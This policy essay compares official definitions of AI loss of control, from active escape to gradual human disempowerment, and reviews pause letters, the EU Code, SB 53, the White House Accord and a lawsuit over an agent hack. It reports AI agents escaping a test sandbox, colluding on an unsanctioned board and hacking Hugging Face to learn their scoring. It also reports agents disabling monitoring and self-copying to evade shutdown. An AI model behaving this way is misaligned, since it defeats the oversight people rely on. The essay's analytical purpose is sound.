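Researchers could learn more by asking forecasters about intermediate steps towards loss of control, such as whether labour's share of US income will fall below 50% by 2035, or whether most software changes at large companies will take effect without human review. Neither event would prove that people had lost control, but comparing the forecasts with what happened would show which forecasters understood how fast human influence was changing.

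### Why the record on AI progress does not settle the matter

Within months, researchers can check some forecasts about AI's abilities. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to predict the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the evaluator METR added a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That result exceeded the public's median forecast and nearly reached the other two, with more than seven months of the year left.

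AI researchers have also brought longer-range forecasts forward. In the AI Impacts survey, the expected date for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047, compared with 2060 in the survey a year earlier. Grace and colleagues found that the expected dates for 21 of 32 narrower tasks had also moved earlier, while the other 11 had moved later. The changes suggest that the speed of progress had surprised many researchers, though they do not prove the earlier forecasts wrong.

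Forecasters' underestimates of AI test scores don't show that they have also underestimated the risk of disempowerment. Test scores depend mostly on the model, whereas social outcomes also depend on laws, costs, habits and resistance. In the payroll data that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied, total employment kept growing while AI models rapidly improved. More capable AI could also help people, for instance by providing better advisers or speeding up alignment research.

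The record is more directly relevant to how likely rapid progress is. If only the institute's slow and rapid scenarios were possible, a person who gave rapid progress a 30% chance and accepted the experts' medians of 2% for slow progress and 10% for rapid should put the risk of a deadly AI catastrophe by 2100 at 4.4%. If results that arrived ahead of forecasts persuaded that person to raise that chance to 70%, the estimated risk would rise to 7.6%. The 10% figure is a judgment about how society would cope with very capable AI, and measuring AI's abilities does not test it.

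## How official documents define loss of control

A law has to define loss of control more exactly than a survey does, because a regulator or judge has to decide whether a particular event counts. A survey can combine extinction and disempowerment in one question and still show that researchers are worried. In 2025 and 2026, governments, legislators and groups of scientists produced at least seven definitions or descriptions of loss of control. Most cover an AI system that escapes human direction, and only one, in a research agenda from Singapore, plainly includes people giving up control themselves.

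The seven documents differ in authority. California's SB 53 is a law, while the EU Code of Practice is a voluntary way to comply with the EU AI Act. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act is a bill in the US Senate, and China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* is guidance. The other three are non-binding scientific reports and statements. The wording of each document is evidence of what problem it was meant to address, but not of how likely that problem is.

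### Two scientific reports with different boundaries

The *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026 defines loss of control by two conditions. General-purpose AI must be operating "outside of anyone's control", and regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible. Neither condition requires a system to disobey, so the definition might also cover systems that a government could remove only at extreme cost. The section deals only with active loss of control, but that limit comes from a footnote rather than the definition.

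The report sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It lists loss of control under malfunctions, along with unreliable software, and risks to human autonomy under systemic risks, along with effects on jobs. This classification fits an agent that resists shutdown, but not the hypothetical city, where every system works as intended.

The section on autonomy is mostly about individuals. It describes autonomy as a capacity for self-rule, the ability to set goals that reflect one's own values and act on them. Much of its evidence concerns lost skills, automation bias and emotional dependence on chatbots. For example, it cites OpenAI's estimate that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show signs of heightened attachment to it.

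Only a short passage near the end covers effects on society. Weaker decision-making skills could make people worse at overseeing AI in critical sectors, and individual losses could add up across economic and political systems until they crossed a threshold. Bengio and colleagues call these possibilities "highly speculative" and note that researchers lack methods for measuring the combined effects.

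That may be a fair judgment, but active loss is speculative too. The same report describes its likelihood, nature and timing as "unusually ambiguous", yet gives it its own section, a table of seven relevant capabilities and a warning that managing it could require substantial advance preparation. Active loss probably gets more attention because researchers can test a model for deception or self-copying but have no similar test for a society. Unfamiliarity with the slow version can't be the reason, because the writing group included Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper on gradual disempowerment, and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who proposed the accumulative hypothesis.

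Five months later, the *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) defined loss of control more broadly. It came out of a conference in May attended by more than 100 people from universities, companies and governments in 13 countries. The two documents share several writers, and Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the first, sat on the steering committee of the second.

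The Singapore Consensus defines loss of control as scenarios in which advanced AI systems come to operate outside human control, "with no clear path to regaining control". The definition includes both passively ceding control and AI systems actively undermining it. The document adds that people might deliberately release highly autonomous agents, and that AI systems might gradually gain economic, cultural and governmental influence. It cites Kulveit and colleagues on the gradual route.

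The first edition's 2025 definition referred to "advanced AI systems such as AGI", as quoted in *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025). The 2026 edition leaves out "such as AGI". This small change matters for passive loss because people can come to depend on systems that fall well short of AGI.

A broad definition does little harm in a research agenda, because the agenda imposes no duties on anyone. The agenda's priorities for loss of control are also much narrower than its definition. They include tests that work even when a model can detect that it is being tested, and clear limits on capabilities that could undermine control. On gradual loss of control, the agenda recommends only that researchers study how it might happen and that scientists and policymakers discuss how to keep meaningful human control over institutions.

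One of its concerns falls between active and passive loss. AI developers increasingly use AI to oversee other AI, including in safety evaluations, so their staff may struggle to understand and check that oversight. This could happen without any system disobeying. The developer would be in much the same position as the city council, whose staff can neither produce nor check the forecasts it receives.

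### Definitions for regulators and legislators

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI offers developers one way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. According to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), they may choose another way, and the European Commission could enforce the underlying rules from August 2026. Appendix 1.4 of the Code's Safety and Security chapter requires signatories to consider four risks: loss of control, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

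The Code describes loss of control as the risk of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The loss does not have to be permanent. The Code separately lists being difficult or impossible to reverse as a feature that can contribute to a systemic risk, but does not require it.

What counts as loss of control depends on whether "ability" means technical or practical ability. A council may be technically able to switch off its AI systems tonight but practically unable to, because replacing them would take four years. The Code's examples of causes favour the technical reading. They include misalignment, deception, self-replication, resistance to new goals and power-seeking, which all concern the model rather than the people who rely on it. The list is open-ended, but a developer has little reason to add its customers' dependence on the model.

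The Code could also cover gradual loss of control because signatories must look for systemic risks beyond the four it names. The examples they must draw on include risks to democratic processes and risks from the concentration of power. However, a systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, so a developer could argue that the city's troubles came from ordinary budgeting software and a shortage of trained sergeants.

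SB 53, which California enacted on 29 September 2025, uses the phrase "loss of control" without defining it. In the text reproduced by AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the phrase appears in the opening findings, next to AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks. The law also counts loss of control of a frontier model as a "critical safety incident" if it causes death or bodily injury. A frontier model is a general-purpose one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations.

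The law comes closest to defining loss of control in its definition of "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. One kind of qualifying incident involves the model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

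The words "single incident" exclude a loss that builds up over ten years, however large it becomes. The law requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The review does not have to consider what counts as catastrophic risk or loss of control.

On the day California enacted SB 53, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in the US Congress. The Senate referred it to its commerce committee, and it remains a proposal. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that the two senators were pressing congressional leaders in September 2026 for a vote on AI legislation.

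Their bill has the broadest definition of active loss, which Stix and colleagues quote in full. An AI system meets the definition if it behaves in any one of seven ways, including breaking rules set by its designers or operators, working beyond its intended scope, pursuing different goals and subverting shutdown. The seventh is a catch-all for a system that "otherwise behaves in an unpredictable manner so as to be harmful to humanity". If the harm requirement applies only to the catch-all, a customer service chatbot that answers in English after its operator told it to use French would count as a loss-of-control scenario.

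The bill also covers some slow social harms, but separately from loss of control. Its list of "adverse AI incidents", in the text published by the U.S. Congress, has one entry for loss-of-control scenarios and another for the significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labour markets. It could count as an adverse incident if the city's residents lost their jobs or their freedom of movement, but probably not if they lost only their influence over the budget.

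The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, produced a statement in Shanghai in 2025. It describes general-purpose AI systems that "come to operate outside of anyone's control, posing catastrophic and existential risks". The first half of this wording closely matches the definition in the *International AI Safety Report*, but the second half refers to the scale of the danger, where the report refers to the difficulty of regaining control. Under the Shanghai wording, a loss of control that people could reverse within a month would qualify if it put millions of lives at risk in the meantime.

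China's framework, also from 2025, warns that AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with people for control, which would be an extreme form of active loss. It treats emotional dependence on humanlike AI as a separate risk.

The table compares the seven texts. "No" in the fourth column means that the text sets no such condition.

| Document | Who loses control | Over what | Must the loss be irreversible? | Does passive loss count? |
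|---|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report* | Everyone | One or more general-purpose AI systems | Yes, or extremely costly to reverse | Not in its section on loss of control |
| *Singapore Consensus* | Humans | Advanced AI systems | There must be no clear way back | Yes |
| Shanghai statement | Everyone | One or more general-purpose AI systems | No, but it must pose catastrophic and existential risks | Not mentioned |
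| EU Code of Practice | Humans | A model | No | Not among the listed causes |
| SB 53 | The developer or user | A frontier model | No | No |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Designers or operators | An AI system | No | No |
| China's framework | Humans | AI that seeks power | No | No, dependence is a separate risk |

As the third column shows, all seven texts concern control over AI, and none defines control over an economy, a government or a culture. The *Singapore Consensus* comes closest when it mentions human control over institutions, but its formal definition is still about whether AI systems are outside human control. People could therefore control every AI system in this sense and still be unable to steer the society those systems run.

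### Two cases under each definition

In one hypothetical case, a company orders one of its AI agents to stop, but the agent has already copied itself to a rented server. The copy keeps working for nine days until the hosting firm finds and deletes it, and nobody is hurt. The other case is the hypothetical city in year ten, assuming that returning to human-written patrol schedules would take four costly years of retraining.

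| Document | The agent | The city |
|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report* | No, because deleting the copy was cheap | Outside the section, though the cost of reversal might qualify |
| *Singapore Consensus* | Only if nobody could see how to stop it | The right kind of loss, but a way back exists |
| Shanghai statement | No, because one harmless copy is not a catastrophic risk | No |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes | Probably not |
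| SB 53 | No, unless it also deceived its developer | No |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Yes | No, though other harms might count |
| China's framework | It resembles the risk described | No |

The agent is a clear example of active loss, but only the EU Code and the Senate bill clearly cover it. The other texts exclude it, or may do so, because people regained control or nobody was hurt. Excluding such cases makes sense in a report on the most extreme outcomes, but it is less helpful to a regulator who wants early warnings, since the first agents to evade shutdown will probably be the easiest to catch.

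SB 53 deals with this partly through its rule on deception. Even if nobody is injured, a critical safety incident can occur when a frontier model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke deception, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An agent that hid its copy from its developer might meet these conditions, but one that hid it only from a customer would not, because the rule mentions only the developer.

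Neither scientific report's definition covers the city. Returning to human schedules would be extremely costly, which meets one of the conditions in the *International AI Safety Report*, but the report's footnote sets passive cases aside. The *Singapore Consensus* includes passive cases but requires that there be no clear path to regaining control. The city has a clear path, although it would involve four years of training and a lost election. A definition that combined the first report's cost condition with the second's inclusion of passive loss would cover the city.

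Whether either case counts as loss of control also depends on when someone applies the definition. On the second day, nobody at the company knew where the copy was, so there was no clear path to stopping it. By the ninth day, it was obvious that there had been one. For the city, the cost of going back is only an estimate until somebody tries. If a definition requires irreversibility, officials can be certain that it is met only after every attempt to recover has failed, when the finding is of little use. Before that, they have to rely on a forecast.

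### Apollo Research's three degrees

Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research compared the definitions and found several disagreements besides reversibility. Some definitions require an AI system more intelligent than people, while others require only a "sufficiently capable" one. Some refer to losing control and others to losing oversight, which is a weaker condition because someone may be unable to monitor a system but still able to stop it. The researchers responded to these differences by dividing loss of control into degrees.

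They collected 12 concrete scenarios from the literature and placed them on a graph with two axes. One is severity, meaning how many people an event affects and how badly. The other is persistence, or how hard it is to interrupt the harm. Stix and colleagues then drew approximate boundaries between three degrees:

- *Deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience but is relatively easy to contain. It stays below the economic threshold that US agencies use for a national-level event.
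- *Bounded loss of control* causes great damage and is difficult to contain, though containment remains possible, perhaps at great cost.
- *Strict loss of control* is permanent and as severe as possible, as when humanity becomes extinct.

The first case would be a deviation. It would become a bounded loss if copies of the agent spread through the computers of hospitals and banks, and engineers needed months and billions of dollars to remove them. Separating deviations from bounded losses is more useful than only sorting events into loss of control and everything else. A government can prepare for a bounded loss without first deciding whether extinction is plausible, and an official can report a deviation without being accused of raising a false alarm.

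Stix and colleagues exclude human disempowerment from their scope in a footnote, because their method could not accommodate its "uncertain nature". They also used economic impact to represent severity, so a society that grew richer while its people lost their influence would score close to zero. Even if that loss were impossible to reverse, it could rank below a long power cut. The strict category would not cover this case either, because people in such a society would still be alive.

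Passive loss still plays a part in their argument. They expect economic and strategic pressure to push organisations into using AI for more important work, with wider access and more permissions. Unless people manage this carefully, society will probably reach a "state of vulnerability". Highly advanced AI systems would then have, or be able to get, enough access and capability to cause loss of control as soon as something went wrong, such as misalignment or an ordinary malfunction.

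For Stix and colleagues, the city's gradual delegation is a precondition for disaster, and the loss of control comes later, when a system fails. Kulveit and colleagues would say that control may already have been lost, even if no system ever fails. The practical advice partly overlaps, since both views favour caution about what AI systems may do without human approval. The views diverge once the systems are reliable. Perfectly dependable systems would remove the risk of failure that worries Stix and colleagues, but they would also give the council even less reason to keep its own experts.

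Other writers count the slow form as loss of control. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, published a month after the playbook, covers routes ranging from AI systems that rapidly copy themselves elsewhere to more gradual ones. Excluding disempowerment was therefore a choice based on what the method could handle, not on an agreed definition of the term.

### What has changed since February 2026

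Definitions that focus on extreme outcomes are easier to dismiss when AI seems too weak to cause them. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control, partly because agents failed on longer tasks and lost track of their progress. Models could not reliably complete important steps in copying themselves, such as passing the identity checks needed to rent computing power. When models undermined oversight in experiments, they usually failed in basic ways or researchers caught them. Models also could not combine such abilities over long periods in the real world.

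Some of this was soon out of date. According to the February report, agents could reliably complete software tasks that take a human programmer about half an hour, and the length of tasks they could manage was doubling about every seven months. In May, METR measured 3.1 hours for the Mythos preview at an 80% success rate. At the earlier pace, that increase would have taken about a year and a half. Part of the jump reflects the age of the report's evidence, since any large report relies on results that are months old when it is published.

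In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated in August and found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be finding out how the evaluation scored them. The February report had described this combination of planning, coordination and hacking against a real target as beyond current systems.

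The *Singapore Consensus* adds evidence about persistence from projects such as Conway and Moltbook, where agents pursued goals with little human help and some earned cryptocurrency to keep themselves running. It reports credible fears among scientists that AI systems may soon become "goal-oriented invasive species in cyberspace". An agent that can pay for its own server depends less on an operator, although a hosting firm can still switch the server off.

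The February report's judgment that AI systems could not yet escape permanently may still be right, but several of the reasons for it have weakened. Nobody has reported agents that survived a determined effort to remove them. The *Singapore Consensus* still described current capabilities as insufficient for loss of control, but it cited the February report for this, and its conference took place two months before the attack on Hugging Face.

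The events also changed how people used the term. In September, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and others wrote to the leaders of the US Senate, accusing AI companies of not being fully open about "loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models". Under the *International AI Safety Report*, incidents that people ended easily would not count as loss of control. The letter's usage is closer to that of the EU Code or the Senate bill.

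A "kill switch" bill unveiled in the House of Representatives in response to the OpenAI hack would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). A switch is a sensible answer to an agent that ignores its operator, but it doesn't help a city council that can already turn its system off and depends on it too much to do so.

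### Reasons for a narrow definition, and its cost

Researchers can test for active loss, which is the strongest practical reason to concentrate on it. They can order a model to stop a thousand times, count how often it carries on, and repeat the test with the next version. The *Singapore Consensus* describes loss-of-control assessment as still more prediction than empirical science, but points to recent experiments on self-copying and resistance to shutdown as a way to make it more concrete. No comparable test exists for a council's loss of influence, although trial votes, deliberate errors and temporary shutdowns could provide parts of one.

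A narrow definition also makes clear who has to act. If a model resists shutdown, its developer can retrain it or withdraw it. In the city, three suppliers delivered what the council ordered, the council saved money, and voters approved of the lower taxes. A law that held the suppliers responsible would punish them for making products that worked. SB 53 and the EU Code both regulate developers, so it would have been odd for either to define loss of control as a harm that developers could do little about.

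Officials also need to distinguish loss of control from ordinary delegation. If the term covered every use of consultants or poorly understood software, it would apply to most government administration, and officials could miss an urgent warning about an escaped agent among thousands of complaints about payroll systems. The Senate bill already has this problem because it counts chatbots that break rules.

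Even the narrow form of loss of control is hard to define. According to RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, governments have no common framework for analysing it, and experts disagree about which capabilities could lead to it and what the best warning signs are. Including passive loss in the definition would make agreement harder.

Regulators will mostly look for what the definitions describe. A state agency that received every report SB 53 requires could truthfully announce each year that no frontier model had escaped control, and people might mistake this for evidence that humans still controlled society. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* on loss of control calls the most dangerous scenario "losing control so gradually that we don't notice until it's too late". None of SB 53's incident categories would cover that scenario,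 because each requires a particular event.

Preventing active loss of control could even speed up passive loss, because human reviewers seem less worth paying for once systems are dependable, as in the example of the two lenders. Tests of obedience would still be worthwhile, because a disobedient system is dangerous whoever depends on it. But a government that treated those tests as proof of human control would overlook passive loss while encouraging it.

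Passive loss could have its own name and test, without widening every definition. The *International AI Safety Report* already contains two parts of such a test. Its definition of loss of control refers to the cost of recovery, which an organisation can estimate by trying to work without its AI. Its section on autonomy mentions "reliance drills", in which organisations check whether their staff depend too heavily on AI. A rule that combined the two would have to apply to the city rather than to its suppliers, which cannot know how many people there can still write a patrol schedule.

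## Rules for AI developers and proposals to pause development

Most laws and proposals that mention loss of control apply to the companies that build AI, not to the cities, banks and hospitals that use it. A regulator can watch a few developers far more easily than millions of their customers. But passive loss of control happens among customers, so a rule for developers can affect it only indirectly, by changing which systems exist, how fast they arrive or what they can do.

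### The pause letter of March 2023

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4. The open letter called on all AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. Laboratories and independent experts would use the pause to write shared safety protocols.

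The signatories asked whether people should "automate away all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones" and "risk loss of control of our civilization". Both questions could describe passive loss. The proposed protocols suited active loss better, because they aimed to make AI systems safe beyond a reasonable doubt, and a safe system can still take over jobs and decisions. One of the letter's longer-term policies, well-funded institutions to cope with economic and political disruption, dealt with the effects of AI that works as intended.

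More than 30,000 people signed the letter, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk. It cited a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who replied that the letter drew attention away from present harms: the exploitation of workers, data theft, the rapid growth of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few companies. Narayanan and Kapoor thought that the letter described speculative versions of real problems. They worried more about companies using AI to take power from workers than about AI making every job obsolete, and more about careless reliance on inaccurate tools than about deliberate disinformation.

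These criticisms count more against the letter's emphasis than against the concern about passive loss of control. Careless reliance on AI and the weaker position of workers are present harms, but also early steps in the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe. By contrast, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought a six-month pause was far too short, and called for an indefinite worldwide halt.

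No leading laboratory paused. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April that the company was not yet training GPT-5, but did not endorse the letter. Musk announced a new AI company, xAI, in July. Governments discussed the subject at Bletchley Park that November but did not adopt the moratorium.

Amodei, who runs Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the idea of a pause "made little sense back then". He argues that nobody could say what to do with the extra time, since the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. He compares studying them to learn about the alignment of later systems to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a fair objection to a pause for alignment research, but it has less force against a pause to give schools, courts and employers time to prepare, because they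 could have started without a more capable model to study.

### Prohibitions and red lines

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a prohibition on developing AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all mental tasks. The prohibition would last until there was broad scientific consensus that development would be safe and controllable, and strong public support. More than 100,000 people signed, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump.

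The preamble mentions economic obsolescence and disempowerment as well as extinction, so it covers more than the risk of a rogue system. But the scientific condition only concerns whether people can control the AI. The condition of public support comes closer to addressing passive loss of control, because people would decide together whether to accept such a powerful technology. However, support at the start might not protect them later. Voters in the hypothetical city approved of the lower taxes and would probably have approved of each new system. The prohibition would not have applied to those systems, because none of them needed to be superintelligent.

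The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched during the United Nations General Assembly in September 2025, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do or be used for. Its initial supporters included more than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates. Their examples included AI that copies itself without permission, AI that people cannot shut down immediately, and AI in command of nuclear weapons. Governments were still far from a general agreement in late September 2026, when Singapore proposed a UN framework convention on AI safety.

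Red lines suit specific acts that inspectors can recognise, but the city crosses no obvious line in any of its ten years. Of the three examples, only the rule on nuclear weapons clearly limits delegation itself. It would reserve one particular decision for humans even if an AI system could make it faster and obeyed every order.

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), whose endorsers include trade unions, Christian groups, the Progressive Democrats of America and the Future of Life Institute, repeats the conditional ban on superintelligence. It adds that people should choose "how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems". The campaign page *Say No To Reckless AI* reproduces the text. The council in the example did choose, one system at a time. Another clause says people should have the "authority and capacity" to understand, guide and override AI. That clause would have been more useful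 to the council, which by year ten still had the authority but had lost the capacity. The declaration sets out principles but does not say who must pay to keep that capacity.

### Duties in the EU, California and New York

Developers who follow the EU Code of Practice must decide before release whether a model's systemic risks are acceptable. According to the *Overview of the Code of Practice*, they first define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that none of their models has reached. They then test the model, add a margin for errors in the tests, and go ahead only if the result is acceptable. If it is not, they must restrict the model, withdraw it or add safeguards and assess it again. They also send the EU's AI Office a report on each model before releasing it.

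California's SB 53 relies more on disclosure. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally, which matters because an AI system can do damage before its developer releases it. All frontier developers, regardless of revenue, must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office.

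New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December on condition that the legislature amend it. The amendments removed the ban and brought the Act close to California's SB 53, but New York kept a shorter deadline than California's for reporting incidents and created an oversight office in its financial regulator.

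| | EU Code of Practice | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Voluntary way to comply with a binding law, which the Commission could enforce from August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
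| Must a developer hold back a model it finds too risky? | Yes | Only if its own framework says so | Only if its own framework says so |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, California's maximum fine is 0.2% of that revenue. A fine that small would not deter a profitable breach by itself, although a public lawsuit could cost the company more in lost customers. The EU's rules, as written, are stronger because the Commission can also demand access to a model or order its recall.

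None of the three requires a developer to find out whether its customers could still manage without its product. The closest requirement is the Code's rule that developers monitor their models and the models' effects after release, using sources such as user feedback and privacy-preserving logs. Sharma and colleagues found signs of disempowerment in logs of this kind. A developer could use the same method to estimate how many organisations let its model make decisions that no person reviews. The Code does not require this estimate, and a developer might welcome a high figure for commercial reasons.

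### The White House Accord

President Trump and the heads or senior executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports, the companies agreed to four layers of protection:

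- controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- a committee of independent board members that receives reports from the others and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The accord creates no legal duties, though it leaves open the possibility of later laws. Trump called it morally binding, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as formal self-regulation.

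It also had no deadlines until the companies agreed on some with the government's AI task force in December. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each company will form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a first board review. Auditors have no deadline for finishing any work, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with one.

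The political scientist Dave Karpf had already doubted that such auditors would be independent. In September, Amodei had proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, citing the supervisors who work inside some banks. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) replies that bank supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He predicts that an evaluator who sits beside Anthropic's staff and earns a fifth of their pay will eventually apply for a job there. He compares such evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed. The United States responded to that scandal with a law and a new regulator for auditors, but the accord provides for neither.

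Even perfect auditors would mostly check for active loss, such as a model hacking systems, helping to make weapons or evading its controls. A model that passed could still replace every budget analyst in the country. The board committee might do a little about passive loss inside AI companies, where staff increasingly rely on AI to check other AI, but only if someone on the board understood the reports well enough to order a repair.

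### The attack on Hugging Face in court

The accord followed a series of incidents in which AI agents entered systems they had no permission to use. In the most serious, which OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026, the company's agents left a supposedly isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Amodei accepts that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, but fears that more capable agents that were equally misaligned could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. This forecast comes from the head of a rival company, though that company's models have also entered outside systems during tests.

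On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, describes two main arguments. One is that OpenAI created a public nuisance by knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards, putting the public and critical infrastructure at risk. The other is that its promises about safety were deceptive. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

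The state therefore presents the July attack as evidence of a wider pattern. Bonta also cites OpenAI's report in October that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and a later research report that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, reports that Bonta considers the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of the company's poor security. This answers the likely defence that nobody could have expected agents to behave this way.

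OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it had since published independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. The point about other laboratories shows a weakness in using a lawsuit as a general rule, though it does not show that OpenAI was careful. An order against one company could leave its competitors free to take the same risks.

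SB 53's rule on loss of control does not cover the attack, because nobody was injured, but a public nuisance claim can rest on a danger to the public in general. This also makes public nuisance law an unusual legal tool for gradual harms, which often leave no single victim with a reason to sue. In 2017, a California appeals court held three companies responsible under public nuisance law for lead paint in older homes, decades after they had sold it.

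Passive loss of control would still be a difficult case. The paint companies had promoted their product for use inside homes while knowing it was poisonous, whereas the city's suppliers sold working software to a council that wanted it. Other courts have also read nuisance law more narrowly. Oklahoma's supreme court, for example, threw out a $465 million judgment against an opioid manufacturer in 2021. The suit against OpenAI could make developers more careful about agents that disobey, but would give them little reason to worry about agents that people trust too much.

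### What a pause would leave running

A rule that stops a dangerous model can prevent the active loss of control the model would have caused. Passive loss of control depends on how people use models that developers have already released, and a pause in training would not remove those models from use.

As a hypothetical example, suppose organisations let AI make 10% of their important decisions, and existing models are good enough to make 40%. If organisations hand over another 5 percentage points a year, they will reach that limit in six years. A two-year pause in training new models would have no effect on delegation while it lasted, because the share would rise from 10% to 20% either way. But if organisations had already delegated 40%, a pause would stop the rise at once.

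If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that organisations take decades to absorb new methods, existing models would keep spreading through much of the economy long into any pause. A pause may affect software development sooner. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI already writes most code changes, so the next model's abilities could matter there almost immediately.

A pause could also cause problems when it ends. If the computing power available to each developer doubled every year, a company that had waited two years could train its next model with four times as much as before the pause. Some of the lost progress would then arrive at once, and users would have less time to adapt than if it had come in smaller steps. A limit on the speed of progress avoids this problem better than a complete stop.

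Amodei now proposes limits of this kind, but *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and people would lose its benefits. The essay instead outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a slower pace at the frontier, and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds the next generation of AI. The speed limits are relevant to passive loss because people may be handing over important decisions fastest at AI companies. If people had to stay involved in designing each new model, they would keep some understanding of how it was made. Karpf's suspicion also applies here, since the leader of a race has the most to gain from rules that hold everyone to a similar pace.

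The time gained by a pause would be easier to use against active loss. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two of alignment research on today's models could greatly reduce the danger, and laboratories already have staff to do it. The only other preparation mentioned for society is public deliberation, and only briefly. Two more years would help the city if it spent them training sergeants to write patrol schedules, but would leave it more dependent than before if it spent them buying more software.

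Stix and colleagues recommend giving an AI system only the permissions it needs for its task, and weighing the benefits of each further permission against the loss of human oversight. This does not depend on delaying development. A developer could build such limits into its products, for instance by selling a budgeting system that can draft budgets but cannot approve them. The limits would slow delegation directly, although customers who want to move faster could switch to a less cautious supplier or approve every draft without reading it.

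### The case for slowing down anyway

Slowing development may still be the most practical single measure against both forms of loss, because few companies can train the most advanced models, while millions of organisations use AI. Six companies signed the White House accord. The Montreal Protocol worked partly because relatively few companies made the chemicals it restricted. A government that limited AI developers would not first have to agree on a definition of passive loss or work out how to measure it in every local authority.

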